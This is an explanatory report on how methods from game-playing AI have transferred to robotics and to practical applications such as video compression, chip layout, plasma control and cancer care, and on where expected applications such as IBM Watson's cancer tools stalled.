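Racing drones reached champion level with far simpler equipment than a robot hand. In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues presented Swift, which won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The 95% interval for its win rate is 39% to 79%, so Swift could compete with champions but was not clearly better than them.

Tang and colleagues attribute much of Swift's success to learned corrections, which its developers applied to both how the drone moved and what it perceived. A later study by Swift's developers found that reinforcement learning had an advantage over conventional control because it could optimise the whole race directly. Conventional systems typically plan a path and then try to follow it, even if the drone can't fly that path well at full speed.

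In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a racing event in Abu Dhabi, using a single forward-facing camera. Like Swift, it carried its own camera and computer, so it depended less on equipment around the course than many laboratory robots do.

But a race takes place on a marked course that developers can prepare for. Tang and colleagues found that learned racing policies were still less robust than human pilots, which restricted the conditions in which the policies could fly. Most tests of learned flight control for small drones took place indoors, without obstacles. A drone that inspects bridges gains little from flying a known route half a second faster, and it must handle gusts, cables and unfamiliar structures.

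### From Gran Turismo to table tennis

Sony AI's GT Sophy reached superhuman level in the racing video game Gran Turismo in 2022. Ace, a table tennis robot the company had started developing in 2020, adopted one of GT Sophy's training methods, a critic with access to perfect information. Peter Dürr, who led the Ace project, had not expected this to work on a physical robot, but Ace's policy learned to combine readings from different sensors and anticipate the ball's path without explicit instructions. GT Sophy therefore supports the claim that training methods can transfer from games to physical machines, although its trained policy could not be used for table tennis.

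Much of Ace's ability comes from equipment that a racing program doesn't need. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* describes Ace as a robot arm with eight joints, supported by 12 high-speed sensors around the court. Nine are ordinary cameras that locate the ball 200 times a second. The other three are event-based sensors, which register only changes in brightness and so can follow the ball's spin. The whole system reacts in about 20 milliseconds, compared with roughly 230 milliseconds for an elite player.

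In April 2025 Ace played five elite players, who had more than ten years' experience and trained for an average of 20 hours a week, and two professionals. Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026) reports that Ace won three of the five elite matches and lost to both professionals, taking one game from one of them. It also coped with balls that clipped the net, which are rare and hard to simulate. AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) reports that Ace returned over 75% of balls with spins of up to 450 radians per second, or about 72 revolutions per second. Spin in the sport can exceed 160 revolutions per second.

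By December 2025 Ace could win one of two matches against professionals, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*. Sony AI then arranged a series of best-of-three matches. The table gives each player's highest career ranking, with men and women ranked separately.

| Date in 2026 | Opponent | Best world ranking | External umpires | Share of matches Ace won |
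|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | Nagao | 195 (women) | No | 100% |
| 26 February | Shiomi | 32 (women) | No | 75% |
| 4 March | Ono | 296 (men) | No | 0% |
| 18 March | Shiomi | 32 (women) | No | 100% |
| 18 March | Okano | 179 (men) | No | 100% |
| 25 March | Kihara | 13 (women) | Yes | 100% |
| 25 March | Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | Yes | 33% |
| 25 March | Igarashi | 211 (men) | Yes | 50% |
| 21 April | Hirano | 5 (women) | Yes | 100% |

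Ace beat Miu Hirano, a former world number five, but lost every match to Ono, whose best ranking was 296th. It won most of its matches against women and had mixed results against men. Hirano thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because a man with a better serve or more power might break through its defence. A buyer who heard only about the win over Hirano would not know which kind of opponent gave Ace trouble.

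All eight players were also new to Ace. Shiomi returned three weeks later and did worse, so there is no sign that one session was enough to find a weakness. Still, none of them had as much time to prepare as Pim Niemeijer had against Ataraxos.

Sony made many changes between the 2025 and 2026 matches. The engineers used data from faster, more competitive play to improve the simulator's models of the ball's flight and its contact with the table and racket, revising both the physics formulas and the learned corrections. They also trained Ace on shots from its earlier matches, including those against professionals.

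The policy network roughly doubled to 4.5 million weights, and the critic grew about eightfold to 51.5 million. In 2025 Ace had switched between several networks to vary its shots, but now a single network produced nine types, combining three directions with three kinds of spin. Training also added a reward for moving into position early, because professionals gave Ace less time to react.

Ace's engineers searched for good serving motions in simulation and then tried them on the robot, where many failed. After they began varying the ball toss in simulation, far fewer serves failed on the robot. They also made the robot's base more than 4 kilograms lighter, fitted stronger motors to two joints and cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5. Ace's shots became faster and carried more spin, though still less than the professionals could produce.

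Because Sony made these changes together and the opponents differed, the scores can't show how much each change helped. Sony says it improved Ace mostly by retraining rather than redesigning it, but the company still needed new motors, new parts and match data from the players it wanted to beat. A business that wants to use Ace's methods for another task would have to collect its own data and perhaps build its own machine.

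Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, said the team wanted to prove that AI could offer a physical experience and that "the technology is ready for that". Peter Stone, its chief scientist, compared Ace to the Apollo programme, which was valuable for the technologies it produced rather than for immediate commercial use. Stone's comparison fits the evidence better than Spranger's claim, since Ace has shown that it can play table tennis and the project did not aim at a particular application.

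Other companies are applying self-play to robots more directly. In September 2026 Skild AI announced that it had trained its general-purpose robot model, S1, to play football in simulation against earlier versions of itself, with scoring as the only objective. Skild says the model learned to dribble, tackle and get up after a fall, and that passing was starting to appear in games with four players (Takahashi, 2026, *Skild AI teaches S1 robot to play soccer*). The company hopes self-play will help robots learn skills that nobody has demonstrated. These behaviours are promising, but a list of them is much weaker evidence than Ace's match record, and a buyer would need success rates on physical robots.

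### Four-legged robots

Reinforcement learning entered commercial use in robots as a way to control walking, without a famous victory over a human champion at that task. Tang and colleagues report that several companies use it to control four-legged robots for industrial inspection, deliveries and rescue work. The first policies controlled walking on flat indoor floors, using only sensors inside the robot. Later ones handled slippery or uneven ground and used cameras to climb stairs.

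The developers used much the same methods as those used for the hand, Swift and Ace. They measured how real motors responded and built models of them, randomised the simulated physics, and trained student policies to imitate teacher policies that had more information. Some added a conventional controller beneath the learned policy to handle disturbances. The most mature systems were trained entirely in simulation and then ran on the robot without further learning.

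A four-legged robot is also fairly stable, so a badly placed foot need not cause a fall, whereas a small control error can bring down a drone or a two-legged robot. Cheap four-legged robots became available, which let more groups test their ideas and share software. Two-legged robots were expensive and had trouble getting up after a fall. Tang and colleagues found in 2024 that learned walking skills were less mature in two-legged robots than in four-legged ones.

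The commercial success is limited to part of the robot's job. A learned policy may control the legs while conventional software plans the route. Learned navigation was not widely used by 2024 because it was harder to explain than conventional software and lacked the same safety guarantees. This division makes sense for an inspection company, which can use the learned part where it works best and keep established methods for the rest.

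Within robotics, reinforcement learning was most mature in an area that had produced no headline game result. Developers in that area had chosen a skill that customers needed, and they could test it where customers would use it.

### What a physical game leaves out

Playing on real equipment removes some of the doubts about a game result, but organisers still control much of the setting. Ace's sensors surround a table of standard size. At a showcase in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid robot exchanged rallies with the Olympic champion Ding Ning. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that the competition's humanoids relied on ten motion-capture cameras around the table and had none of their own. OpenAI's hand worked inside a purpose-built cage with three cameras and a system that tracked its fingertips.

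A factory can install cameras around a fixed workstation, so this arrangement may suit some jobs very well, but it is much harder to provide in a patient's home or on a building site. The drop in the hand's performance without its sensor-equipped cube shows how much one convenient source of information can matter. A buyer can ask which sensors the demonstration needed and what happens when one is blocked or moves out of position.

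The objects and goals in a game also stay the same. A table tennis ball always has the same size and weight, and a racing drone has to pass through a known set of gates. But a warehouse robot may have to handle a torn bag, a box with a missing label or a new product that arrived that morning.

Mistakes in a match have small consequences, and a player can make many and still win. A player who wins a game 11–8 has lost 8 of the 19 points, or 42%. Many of those points reflect the opponent's skill, so 42% isn't an error rate, but the scoring still allows failures that would be too frequent in a hospital or on an assembly line. When OpenAI's robot hand dropped the cube, the trial ended and nobody was hurt. People who played Ace early on wore helmets, pads and glasses, and Sony removed some of this protection only as it tested the robot further and obtained safety certification.

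The people who built a robot are usually nearby during tests. OpenAI's staff reset the cube's sensors before every trial, manually adjusted the limits on the hand's motors to prevent damage, and monitored the equipment so they could fix faults quickly. They also worked with the manufacturer to strengthen parts that kept breaking, and made the finger tendons last roughly five to ten times longer. A company that wants to run a robot for three shifts a day needs to know how many hours it works between repairs and how often someone has to step in, which a match score doesn't show.

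## Where game-playing methods entered practical use

Game-playing methods have reached routine use mainly in software that doesn't have to control machinery. YouTube compresses some of its videos with MuZero, and Google manufactures chips with layouts produced by a reinforcement-learning program. People often cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as another example. These projects differ widely in how much they drew on game-playing programs, so a buyer who hears one cited needs to know which of its methods, if any, came from those programs.

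### How to trace what transferred

The most direct transfer from a game to practical use would be to reuse the trained program, including the weights it learned. A project can also train the same algorithm on new data, or it may reuse only engineering, such as training software or a type of neural network. A project may also share only staff, funding and the confidence that came from winning with the original game project.

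A project's technical paper usually has enough detail to show whether the project reused a trained game-playing program, its algorithm, or its people. If training started from random weights and new data, the project did not reuse the trained program. A reader can check for the algorithm by looking for the main parts of AlphaGo's design: a policy and a value function, self-play, and tree search. Author lists show whether people moved from one project to the other.

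A method shared by AlphaGo and a later project may be older than both. AlphaGo's policy network, for example, learned through an update rule that the computer scientist Ronald Williams had published in 1992. A later project that uses reinforcement learning may therefore have taken nothing from AlphaGo, even if the same company built it.

No program trained on a game did the practical job in any of the cases below. These cases are evidence for or against the method claim, but they don't support the system claim.

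### Video compression

Video services shrink their files with programs called codecs, and YouTube widely uses one called VP9. For each frame, VP9 chooses a number from 0 to 255 that sets how strongly to compress it. A low number keeps more detail but uses more data, and the whole video has to fit a target size. If a video shows someone talking and then a football match, any data the codec uses for the talk is unavailable for the match.

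Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, treated these choices as moves in a single-player game. They reused nearly all of MuZero's algorithm, including its learned model and tree search, but trained new weights on 20,000 short videos. Their team included two of MuZero's creators, Julian Schrittwieser and Thomas Hubert.

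The main addition was a definition of winning, because compression has no opponent. A score that combined quality and file size would need a different balance for every video and target size. The team tried a standard method for finding that balance during training, but it was hard to tune and gave poor results. Instead, they compared each attempt with running averages of the quality and excess size of the program's earlier attempts at the same video and target size. If the new attempt and the earlier average both met the target, the attempt won if its quality was higher. Otherwise, it won if it exceeded the target by less. A win earned +1 and a loss −1, much as in Go.

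On 3,062 test clips, the program needed 4.72% less data than VP9's usual controller for the same quality. A variant that was also rewarded for smaller files saved 6.28%. The usual controller exceeded the target size on 64% of the clips, compared with 20% for the program and 16% for the variant.

Those savings depend on the measure of quality. The team's main measure compares the original and compressed pictures pixel by pixel. On VMAF, which measures how good a video looks to people, the savings were only 0.53% and 1.88%.

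The tests also left out the tree search, the best-known part of AlphaGo's design, because a codec has to choose quickly. The search had helped to train the controller, but when compressing the test clips, the controller took the option its policy gave the highest probability.

YouTube then began using the system on part of its live traffic, with an average saving of 4%, according to DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022). Kahn (2022), in *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go*, reported no noticeable loss of quality. The announcement came just over two years after the first MuZero paper, but work on the application had started well before the announcement, since the BBC's *DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube* mentioned it when covering MuZero as DeepMind's latest program.

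Compressing video was unusually like a game. The team could run the real codec as an exact simulator and compress the same video as often as they liked. A bad decision produced a slightly larger file or slightly blurrier video, and VP9's usual controller was always available as a fallback.

### Algorithms as games

DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) and AlphaDev (2023) kept even more of the original design. Both adapt AlphaZero, use tree search, and treat algorithm design as a single-player game.

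AlphaTensor searched for ways to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers, with less computation. Multiplying two 2 by 2 matrices ordinarily takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4 by 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 by 2 matrix of smaller blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

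In AlphaTensor's game, the board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the whole problem. Each move subtracts a simpler array, which stands for one multiplication, and the game ends when only zeros remain. A shorter game therefore gives an algorithm with fewer multiplications. AlphaTensor found a solution with 47 multiplications for 4 by 4 matrices, but it works only in an arithmetic whose only numbers are 0 and 1. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor did not improve on the existing solution with 49 multiplications.

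AlphaDev built short sorting programs one processor instruction at a time, with rewards for correctness and speed. Developers added its routines to the C++ library of LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools, so ordinary software now runs them. DeepMind reported that the routines sped up sorting by up to 70% for very short lists and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000 items.

A later DeepMind program, AlphaEvolve, also found a new way to multiply matrices, using language models instead of the game-playing algorithm that had already succeeded at this problem. The language models propose changes to a program, and AlphaEvolve keeps and develops the versions that score best. This process only loosely resembles AlphaGo's search for the best move, though Hassabis likens the two.

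### Cooling plants

The cooling system that Luo and colleagues tested on a university campus and in a large commercial building drew much less on game-playing methods. At each step, it generated 100,000 combinations of settings, and neural networks predicted how much energy each would use and whether it would break a limit. The system discarded the combinations likely to break a limit, then usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, with some allowance for uncertainty. It sometimes tried a less certain option to learn more, and it retrained the networks every day.

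Luo and colleagues describe their method as a form of policy iteration, which alternates between estimating how well a policy performs and improving it. It involved no opponent, self-play or tree search. For policy iteration, they cite a 1998 textbook, published nearly two decades before AlphaGo.

For three months at each site, the researchers alternated control daily between the new system and the usual controller, which follows fixed rules. They ignored the first two hours after each change and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The new system used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had improved the usual controller before the trials, so the new system was compared with a better controller than an average plant would have.

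Savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy demand, when the equipment ran close to its limits and there were fewer choices. Neither trial covered a full year, so annual savings could differ. The building's own software checked every action and could alter unsafe ones or return control to the usual system.

Neither site was a data centre, although Luo and colleagues say their algorithm resembles the one that cools Google's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the trials as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It would count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning only if a public first-hand source ruled out predictive control, in which software forecasts the results of its options and picks the best. The system in the trials was itself close to the boundary between the two methods. The label may not matter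 to a building owner, but a supplier who presents the system behind the savings as a descendant of AlphaGo is assuming that it counts as reinforcement learning.

### Plasma control

Researchers study nuclear fusion as a source of power using tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that hold plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas, in magnetic fields. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022) describes neural networks trained to control TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. A single network set the voltages for 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. Engineers would normally divide that work among several controllers and redesign them for each new plasma shape.

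The team again used no self-play or tree search. They trained a small, fast policy with the help of a much larger critic, as Sony did for its table tennis robot. They trained it in a physics simulator with added delays, sensor noise and variations in the plasma. When a run reached conditions where they knew the simulator was inaccurate, they ended the run and penalised the policy, so it learned to avoid those conditions.

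The policies then ran on TCV without further tuning. A conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the policy at a set time. In a basic test, the average error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma's current and 0.75 centimetres in its shape, within the targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. Another policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for a fifth of a second. Degrave and colleagues thought existing methods could probably do this too, but only with a great deal of design work.

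A year later, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* that several drawbacks had limited the method's use. Training was slow, partly because the simulator took about two seconds to compute each ten-thousandth of a second of plasma, so simulating one full second took more than five hours. The team cut one policy's training from about 40 hours to 10 by starting some practice runs partway through the task. They also changed the rewards to make control more precise. The table shows the average error in the plasma's shape for one task.

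| Policy | Error in simulator | Error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Updated training | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Updated training and new rewards | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The new rewards halved the error in the simulator but increased it on the machine. The team suspected the plasma's electrical resistance had been near the edge of the range used in training. In a harder test, another policy placed two key points of the magnetic field much more accurately than before, then lost control of the plasma 0.58 seconds after taking over.

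Some of the researchers from the 2022 project, including Federico Felici, have since tried a more conservative design on TCV, described in *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (Wang, Mele and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a neural network to imitate an existing physics calculation. The network works out what current each coil should carry, and conventional controllers produce those currents and enforce the machine's limits. The design does not use reinforcement learning, and the paper mentions concerns about how well that method transfers from simulation and whether it is compatible with protecting the machine.

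Other researchers still pursue the original approach, as in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026). Google DeepMind (2025) announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company whose SPARC tokamak is meant to produce more power than it consumes. The company's *Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next level* describes a plan for AI to guide SPARC's control system. In 2026 Felici and Jonas Buchli, who met on the TCV project, raised 3 million Swiss francs for a company that builds control systems for fusion machines, according to Fusion Energy Base's *Fusionality raises CHF 3 million to build operations infrastructure for fusion machines*. So far, the TCV project has led to partnerships and a new company more than to wider use of its controller.

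The same is true across DeepMind's applied work. For example, Daniel Mankowitz led the AlphaDev paper and worked on the video, cooling and 2023 plasma projects, although the four systems share little beyond reinforcement learning.

### Chip layout

AlphaChip, a Google program, places components within a section, or block, of a computer chip. Its reward depends on estimates of wire length, component density and wiring congestion. The program trains on some blocks before it is used on new ones. On one open-source processor, a version with this prior training took six hours to reach a quality that a version without it only approached after 48 hours.

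*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists the layouts that Google has used in its chips. There were 10 in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, three generations of its AI chips, and 7 in Axion, a processor for data centres. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, has extended the method for its own designs.

Researchers have disputed AlphaChip's results for years. In 2023 Cheng and colleagues published tests of a version they had largely rebuilt and questioned Google's performance claims. Igor Markov, a chip-design specialist, later accused the AlphaChip team of reporting results selectively and publishing work that others could not reproduce. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, added a note that it was investigating.

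Goldie and colleagues reply that Cheng's group tested a weaker method. They say the group skipped the practice on other blocks, used one-twentieth as many programs to collect experience and half as many graphics processors, and stopped training too early. Its test chips also used older manufacturing processes. They add that Markov did not disclose that he had co-written one of the studies he reviewed or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. *Nature* ended its investigation in 2024 with an addendum that they say upheld the work.

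Goldie and her co-authors have an interest too, since they created AlphaChip or worked on it at Google. Their objection about practice is still sound, because a test that doesn't let a program learn from earlier chips is weak evidence about a program designed to do that. The repeated use of AlphaChip's layouts is also good evidence that they work, since Google has billions of dollars at stake in its TPUs and little reason to accept worse chips for the sake of a research paper.

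It is harder to tell how much better AlphaChip is than the alternatives. In a blind internal study in 2020, it beat one leading commercial program on 13 chip blocks, lost on four and tied on three. Against another, it won on 15, lost on one and tied on four. But the software licences prohibit public comparisons, so outsiders can't examine the details. A chip company would have to run its own trial, after training AlphaChip on the company's earlier designs.

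Goldie and colleagues recall that Google's TPU chip designers took a long time to trust AlphaChip, even after it was beating human experts on the usual measures. The designers could adopt it one block at a time, and they used more of its layouts in each new generation of the chip.

Goldie and colleagues compare testing AlphaChip without practice to testing a version of AlphaGo that has never seen a game. The comparison explains their complaint, but it doesn't show that AlphaChip was derived from AlphaGo. Both systems use reinforcement learning and benefit from long practice, but AlphaChip has no opponent and doesn't use tree search.

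### Mathematical proofs

A computer can check a formal mathematical proof by fixed rules, much as it can score a game of Go. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, the computer checks every step and accepts or rejects the result. A program can therefore attempt millions of proofs and get a reliable score for each without a human judge.

AlphaProof combined this checker with a language model and AlphaZero's learning and search methods. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, and a separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Their combined result met the silver-medal standard. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

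Even AlphaProof depended on a language model. It needed a vast supply of practice problems, and a version of Google's Gemini produced them by translating ordinary mathematical questions into Lean. AlphaZero's reinforcement learning methods were also essential, because they let the program learn from every proof the checker accepted and so improve beyond its examples.

At the next Olympiad, in 2025, a version of Gemini reached the gold-medal standard. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit and without Lean. Hassabis says its approach was "inspired by AlphaGo", a much weaker connection than he describes for AlphaProof, where he names the algorithms that carried over.

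Lean checks whether a proof is correct, however it was produced, so its results don't show how much search, reinforcement learning or a language model's knowledge contributed. Language models probably deserve most of the credit for general mathematical ability, since they supply the knowledge and can work on problems that nobody has translated into a formal language. Game-playing research contributed a way to improve on human examples by trying many options and learning from those that succeed. This works best where success is easy to check. A supplier who cites AI-written proofs in support of an AI system for hospital management would need to explain what will check that system's output as Lean checks proofs.

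### AlphaFold's debt to AlphaGo

AlphaFold 2 is the most valuable achievement people attribute to AlphaGo, and one of the least similar to it. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from the order of those molecules. According to Hassabis, DeepMind has used it to predict structures for all 200 million known proteins, and more than 3 million researchers use the resulting database.

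AlphaFold 2 learned mainly by comparing its predictions with protein structures that scientists had already worked out in laboratories and placed in a public database. It also used the sequences of related proteins, which hold clues about which parts of the protein chain lie close together. The network produces a structure directly, with no opponent, self-play or search through possible moves. Its training was closer to the first stage of AlphaGo's, in which AlphaGo learned to predict human experts' moves, than to the reinforcement learning that followed. Learning from known answers was already standard long before either program.

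Hassabis's account is consistent with this. He presents protein folding as the first scientific problem DeepMind took on after the match, but he names no part of AlphaGo that AlphaFold reused. He describes AlphaFold as benefiting from the confidence and ambition that AlphaGo left behind, and from an organisation that could pay for years of work on a hard problem.

That inheritance may have been decisive, and AlphaFold might not exist if AlphaGo had lost. But that would be because of how DeepMind chose and funded its projects, which gives a factory or an airline no reason to expect self-play training to work on its own problem.

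### What the successful projects had in common

The table compares the projects outside mathematics. Tang and colleagues designed their scale of real-world success for robots, so the levels here are rough judgements.

| Project | Simulator or checker | Numerical goal | Fallback | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video compression | The real codec | Quality within a target size | VP9's usual controller | 5 |
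| AlphaTensor | Exact arithmetic | Number of multiplications | Existing algorithms | 1 |
| AlphaDev | Running the code on test inputs | Correctness and speed | Existing sorting routines | 5 |
| Cooling trials | None, only records and the live plant | Energy use within limits | The usual controller | 3 |
| TCV plasma control | Approximate physics simulator | Distance from target current and shape | Limited once the policy has taken over | 2 |
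| AlphaChip | Estimates of layout quality | Wire length, crowding and congestion | Layouts from engineers or other software | 5 |
| AlphaFold 2 | Structures measured in laboratories | Distance from the known structure | Laboratory measurement | 5 |

Every project had a numerical goal, and most had a good simulator or checker. The cooling trials show that a simulator isn't necessary if the process is slow, the usual controller can take over, and someone is willing to let the system learn on real equipment. Plasma control had a simulator good enough to produce working policies but has not moved beyond experiments.

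Mistakes in the projects at level 5 also did little harm or could be caught before they did any. Engineers can reject a poor chip layout before anyone manufactures it, programmers can test a sorting routine before they release it, and a badly compressed video does little harm. By contrast, a plasma controller acts on an expensive machine thousands of times a second, too fast for a person to review its decisions.

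A list of successes gives some idea of how much a success is worth, but not of how often such attempts succeed. MuZero's gain on YouTube was 4%, and the cooling system's was 9% to 13%. A 4% saving is valuable to a company that streams as much video as YouTube, but a small business with the same percentage saving might never recover the cost of developing the system.

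## Where expected applications stalled

Some applications that companies or researchers expected from game-playing AI never arrived, and at least one arrived and then disappeared. The causes varied, and in one case the application stalled even though the program worked well.

### Watson after *Jeopardy!*

In February 2011 Watson, an IBM question-answering computer, beat two record-setting champions of the American TV quiz show *Jeopardy!* Watson finished with $77,147, Ken Jennings with $24,000 and Brad Rutter with $21,600, according to Communications of the ACM. The next day IBM advertised that it was already exploring uses for Watson in health care, finance, law and academia.

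Lohr (2021), in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*, reports that David Ferrucci, the scientist behind Watson, warned his colleagues to be careful about what they promised. His reasons were that the team had built Watson to recognise word patterns and predict the answers to trivia questions, and that it might well fail a second-grade reading test. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, recalled recommending narrow demonstrations, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug, but IBM chose to recommend cancer treatments instead.

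A *Jeopardy!* clue has one accepted answer, and contestants learn at once whether they got it right. Cancer specialists may disagree about the best treatment for a patient, and the outcome may take years to appear.

In 2012 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began working with IBM on a system that would read patients' records and medical journals, then recommend treatments. The original contract was for $2.4 million, but the hospital eventually paid IBM $39 million, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Reality Check for IBM's AI Ambitions* (2017). Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* reported that a University of Texas audit put total spending on outside firms at $62.1 million, excluding the hospital's staff time. The hospital shelved the project in late 2016, before the system had gone beyond pilot tests.

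Lynda Chin, who led the project, said teaching Watson to read medical records was much harder than anyone had expected, because the records were full of abbreviations, errors and different writing styles. She also thought that even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which groups responded to which treatments. During the project, the hospital switched to a new records system, and Watson could not get patient data from it.

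IBM called the project a success that the hospital could probably have put into use, and said the system's recommendations matched those of experts 90% of the time. Both accounts come from interested parties, since IBM had a product to defend and the audit had found breaches of purchasing rules under Chin's leadership. The auditors expressly gave no opinion on whether the system worked. The evidence suggests both poor management and technical trouble, but doesn't show which did more damage.

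### Watson's cancer recommendations

IBM developed a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. In 2017, the medical news site STAT investigated it in an article that Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Watson searched the medical literature for supporting studies, but its recommendations came entirely from training by the hospital's doctors. They taught it their preferred treatments rather than using data on how long patients lived.

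At a training session on bladder cancer, doctors had to decide what Watson should recommend after six rounds of chemotherapy had failed. They had little evidence for any of the options but still had to mark each as recommended, acceptable or not recommended. More computing power would not have settled the question, because nobody knew the right answer.

Most studies of Watson for Oncology measured how often it agreed with local doctors. At a Danish hospital, it agreed with them about 33% of the time, and the hospital decided not to buy it. A 2026 systematic review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, covers 26 studies of Watson, with agreement ranging from 23.2% to 95.83%. Agreement was generally lower for advanced disease, for older patients and where hospitals had limited access to the recommended treatments. Agreement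 rates don't show whether patients did better, or whether Watson or the doctors were wrong when they disagreed.

In 2018 STAT obtained internal IBM slides that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson. In one case, Watson suggested a drug for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carried a warning against its use in patients with serious bleeding. According to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018), Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the errors arose in system testing, not in advice about real patients. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) reports that no patients were harmed.

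IBM said in 2018 that its Watson products for cancer and genomics had supported the care of 84,000 patients at 230 hospitals. Doctors at a hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer specialists followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. That may have been its most valuable use, because the alternative was relying on a generalist with little cancer training. But nobody had published a study of how patients fared.

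The income was small for a company of IBM's size. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient in 2017, so 84,000 patients at the highest price would have brought in $84 million. By 2021 IBM had spent more than $4 billion buying health-data companies, though those companies also had their own products to sell.

IBM stopped offering Watson for Oncology at the end of 2020. In January 2022 the investment firm Francisco Partners (2022) announced that it would buy data and analytics assets from IBM's Watson Health business. The sale did not include the core Watson technology, and the price was reportedly more than $1 billion, according to *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* (Ridley, 2022).

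### DeepMind and the National Grid

In 2017 DeepMind was in talks with National Grid, which ran Britain's electricity transmission system. Hassabis said it would be "amazing" to save 10% of the country's energy use through optimisation, without new infrastructure, as Current News' *National Grid in talks to use AI* reported. A National Grid spokesperson said the discussions were in the "very early stages", according to Silicon UK's *Google DeepMind In Talks With UK National Grid*.

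The idea followed AlphaGo's victories, but its direct basis was DeepMind's work in Google's data centres. ITPro's *DeepMind discusses AI with the National Grid* cites a 40% reduction in the energy used for cooling there. That figure doesn't apply to a data centre's whole electricity bill. If cooling accounted for a quarter of the bill, the overall saving would be

0.25 × 40% = 10%

Even a 10% saving at a data centre would be hard to repeat across a country. Google could change the settings on its own cooling equipment. National Grid had to match supply to demand, but it didn't control the heating, machinery and appliances that used the electricity. Better forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output could reduce the need for backup power stations, but wouldn't by themselves make a factory or a home use less electricity.

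Neither company appears to have announced a working system from the talks, and it is unclear how or why they ended. A disagreement over money, data or responsibility for failures could have ended them. The case is therefore weak evidence about what the technology could do, since there was no public trial of it.

National Grid has since tested AI in a different role. Over five days in December 2025, a London data centre received more than 200 simulated requests to reduce its electricity use. It responded to each one, cutting its use by up to 40% while its computing work continued as normal, according to Electrical Review's *UK-first AI grid trial cuts London data centre power demand* (2026). In one test it shed 30% of its load in about 30 seconds. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* presents this as a way to manage peaks in demand, which is different from saving a tenth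 of the country's energy.

### Reinforcement learning for sepsis

Treating sepsis looks something like a game, because doctors make a series of decisions and the patient then survives or dies. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London and their colleagues presented the AI Clinician, which used reinforcement learning to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It learned from the records of 96,000 US patients, according to the college's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

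The AI Clinician sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of doses every four hours. It earned +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, much as AlphaGo earned +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. But AlphaGo could try a move and see what happened, while the AI Clinician could learn only from treatments that doctors had already given.

The system's developers estimated that its choices were better on average than the doctors'. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses it would have recommended. Neither result came from treating patients on its advice.

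Researchers can estimate how a new policy would perform by giving more weight to past patients whose treatment resembled what the policy would have chosen. A standard method multiplies a ratio for every decision in a patient's record:

w = ∏ π(a|s) / b(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy would choose dose a in state s, and b(a|s) is the estimated probability that doctors would. If the policy always chooses one dose in each state, a single different choice by a doctor reduces the weight on that patient's data to zero.

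Suppose treatment lasts three days, with a decision every four hours, or 18 decisions in all. If doctors independently make the policy's choice half the time, the chance that a patient's whole treatment matches is

0.5¹⁸ = 1 in 262,144

On average, fewer than one of 96,000 patients would receive treatment that fully matched the policy. If doctors agreed with the policy 80% of the time, about 1,700 would. Researchers can soften the policy so that partial matches count, but then they are evaluating a slightly different policy from the one they propose to use.

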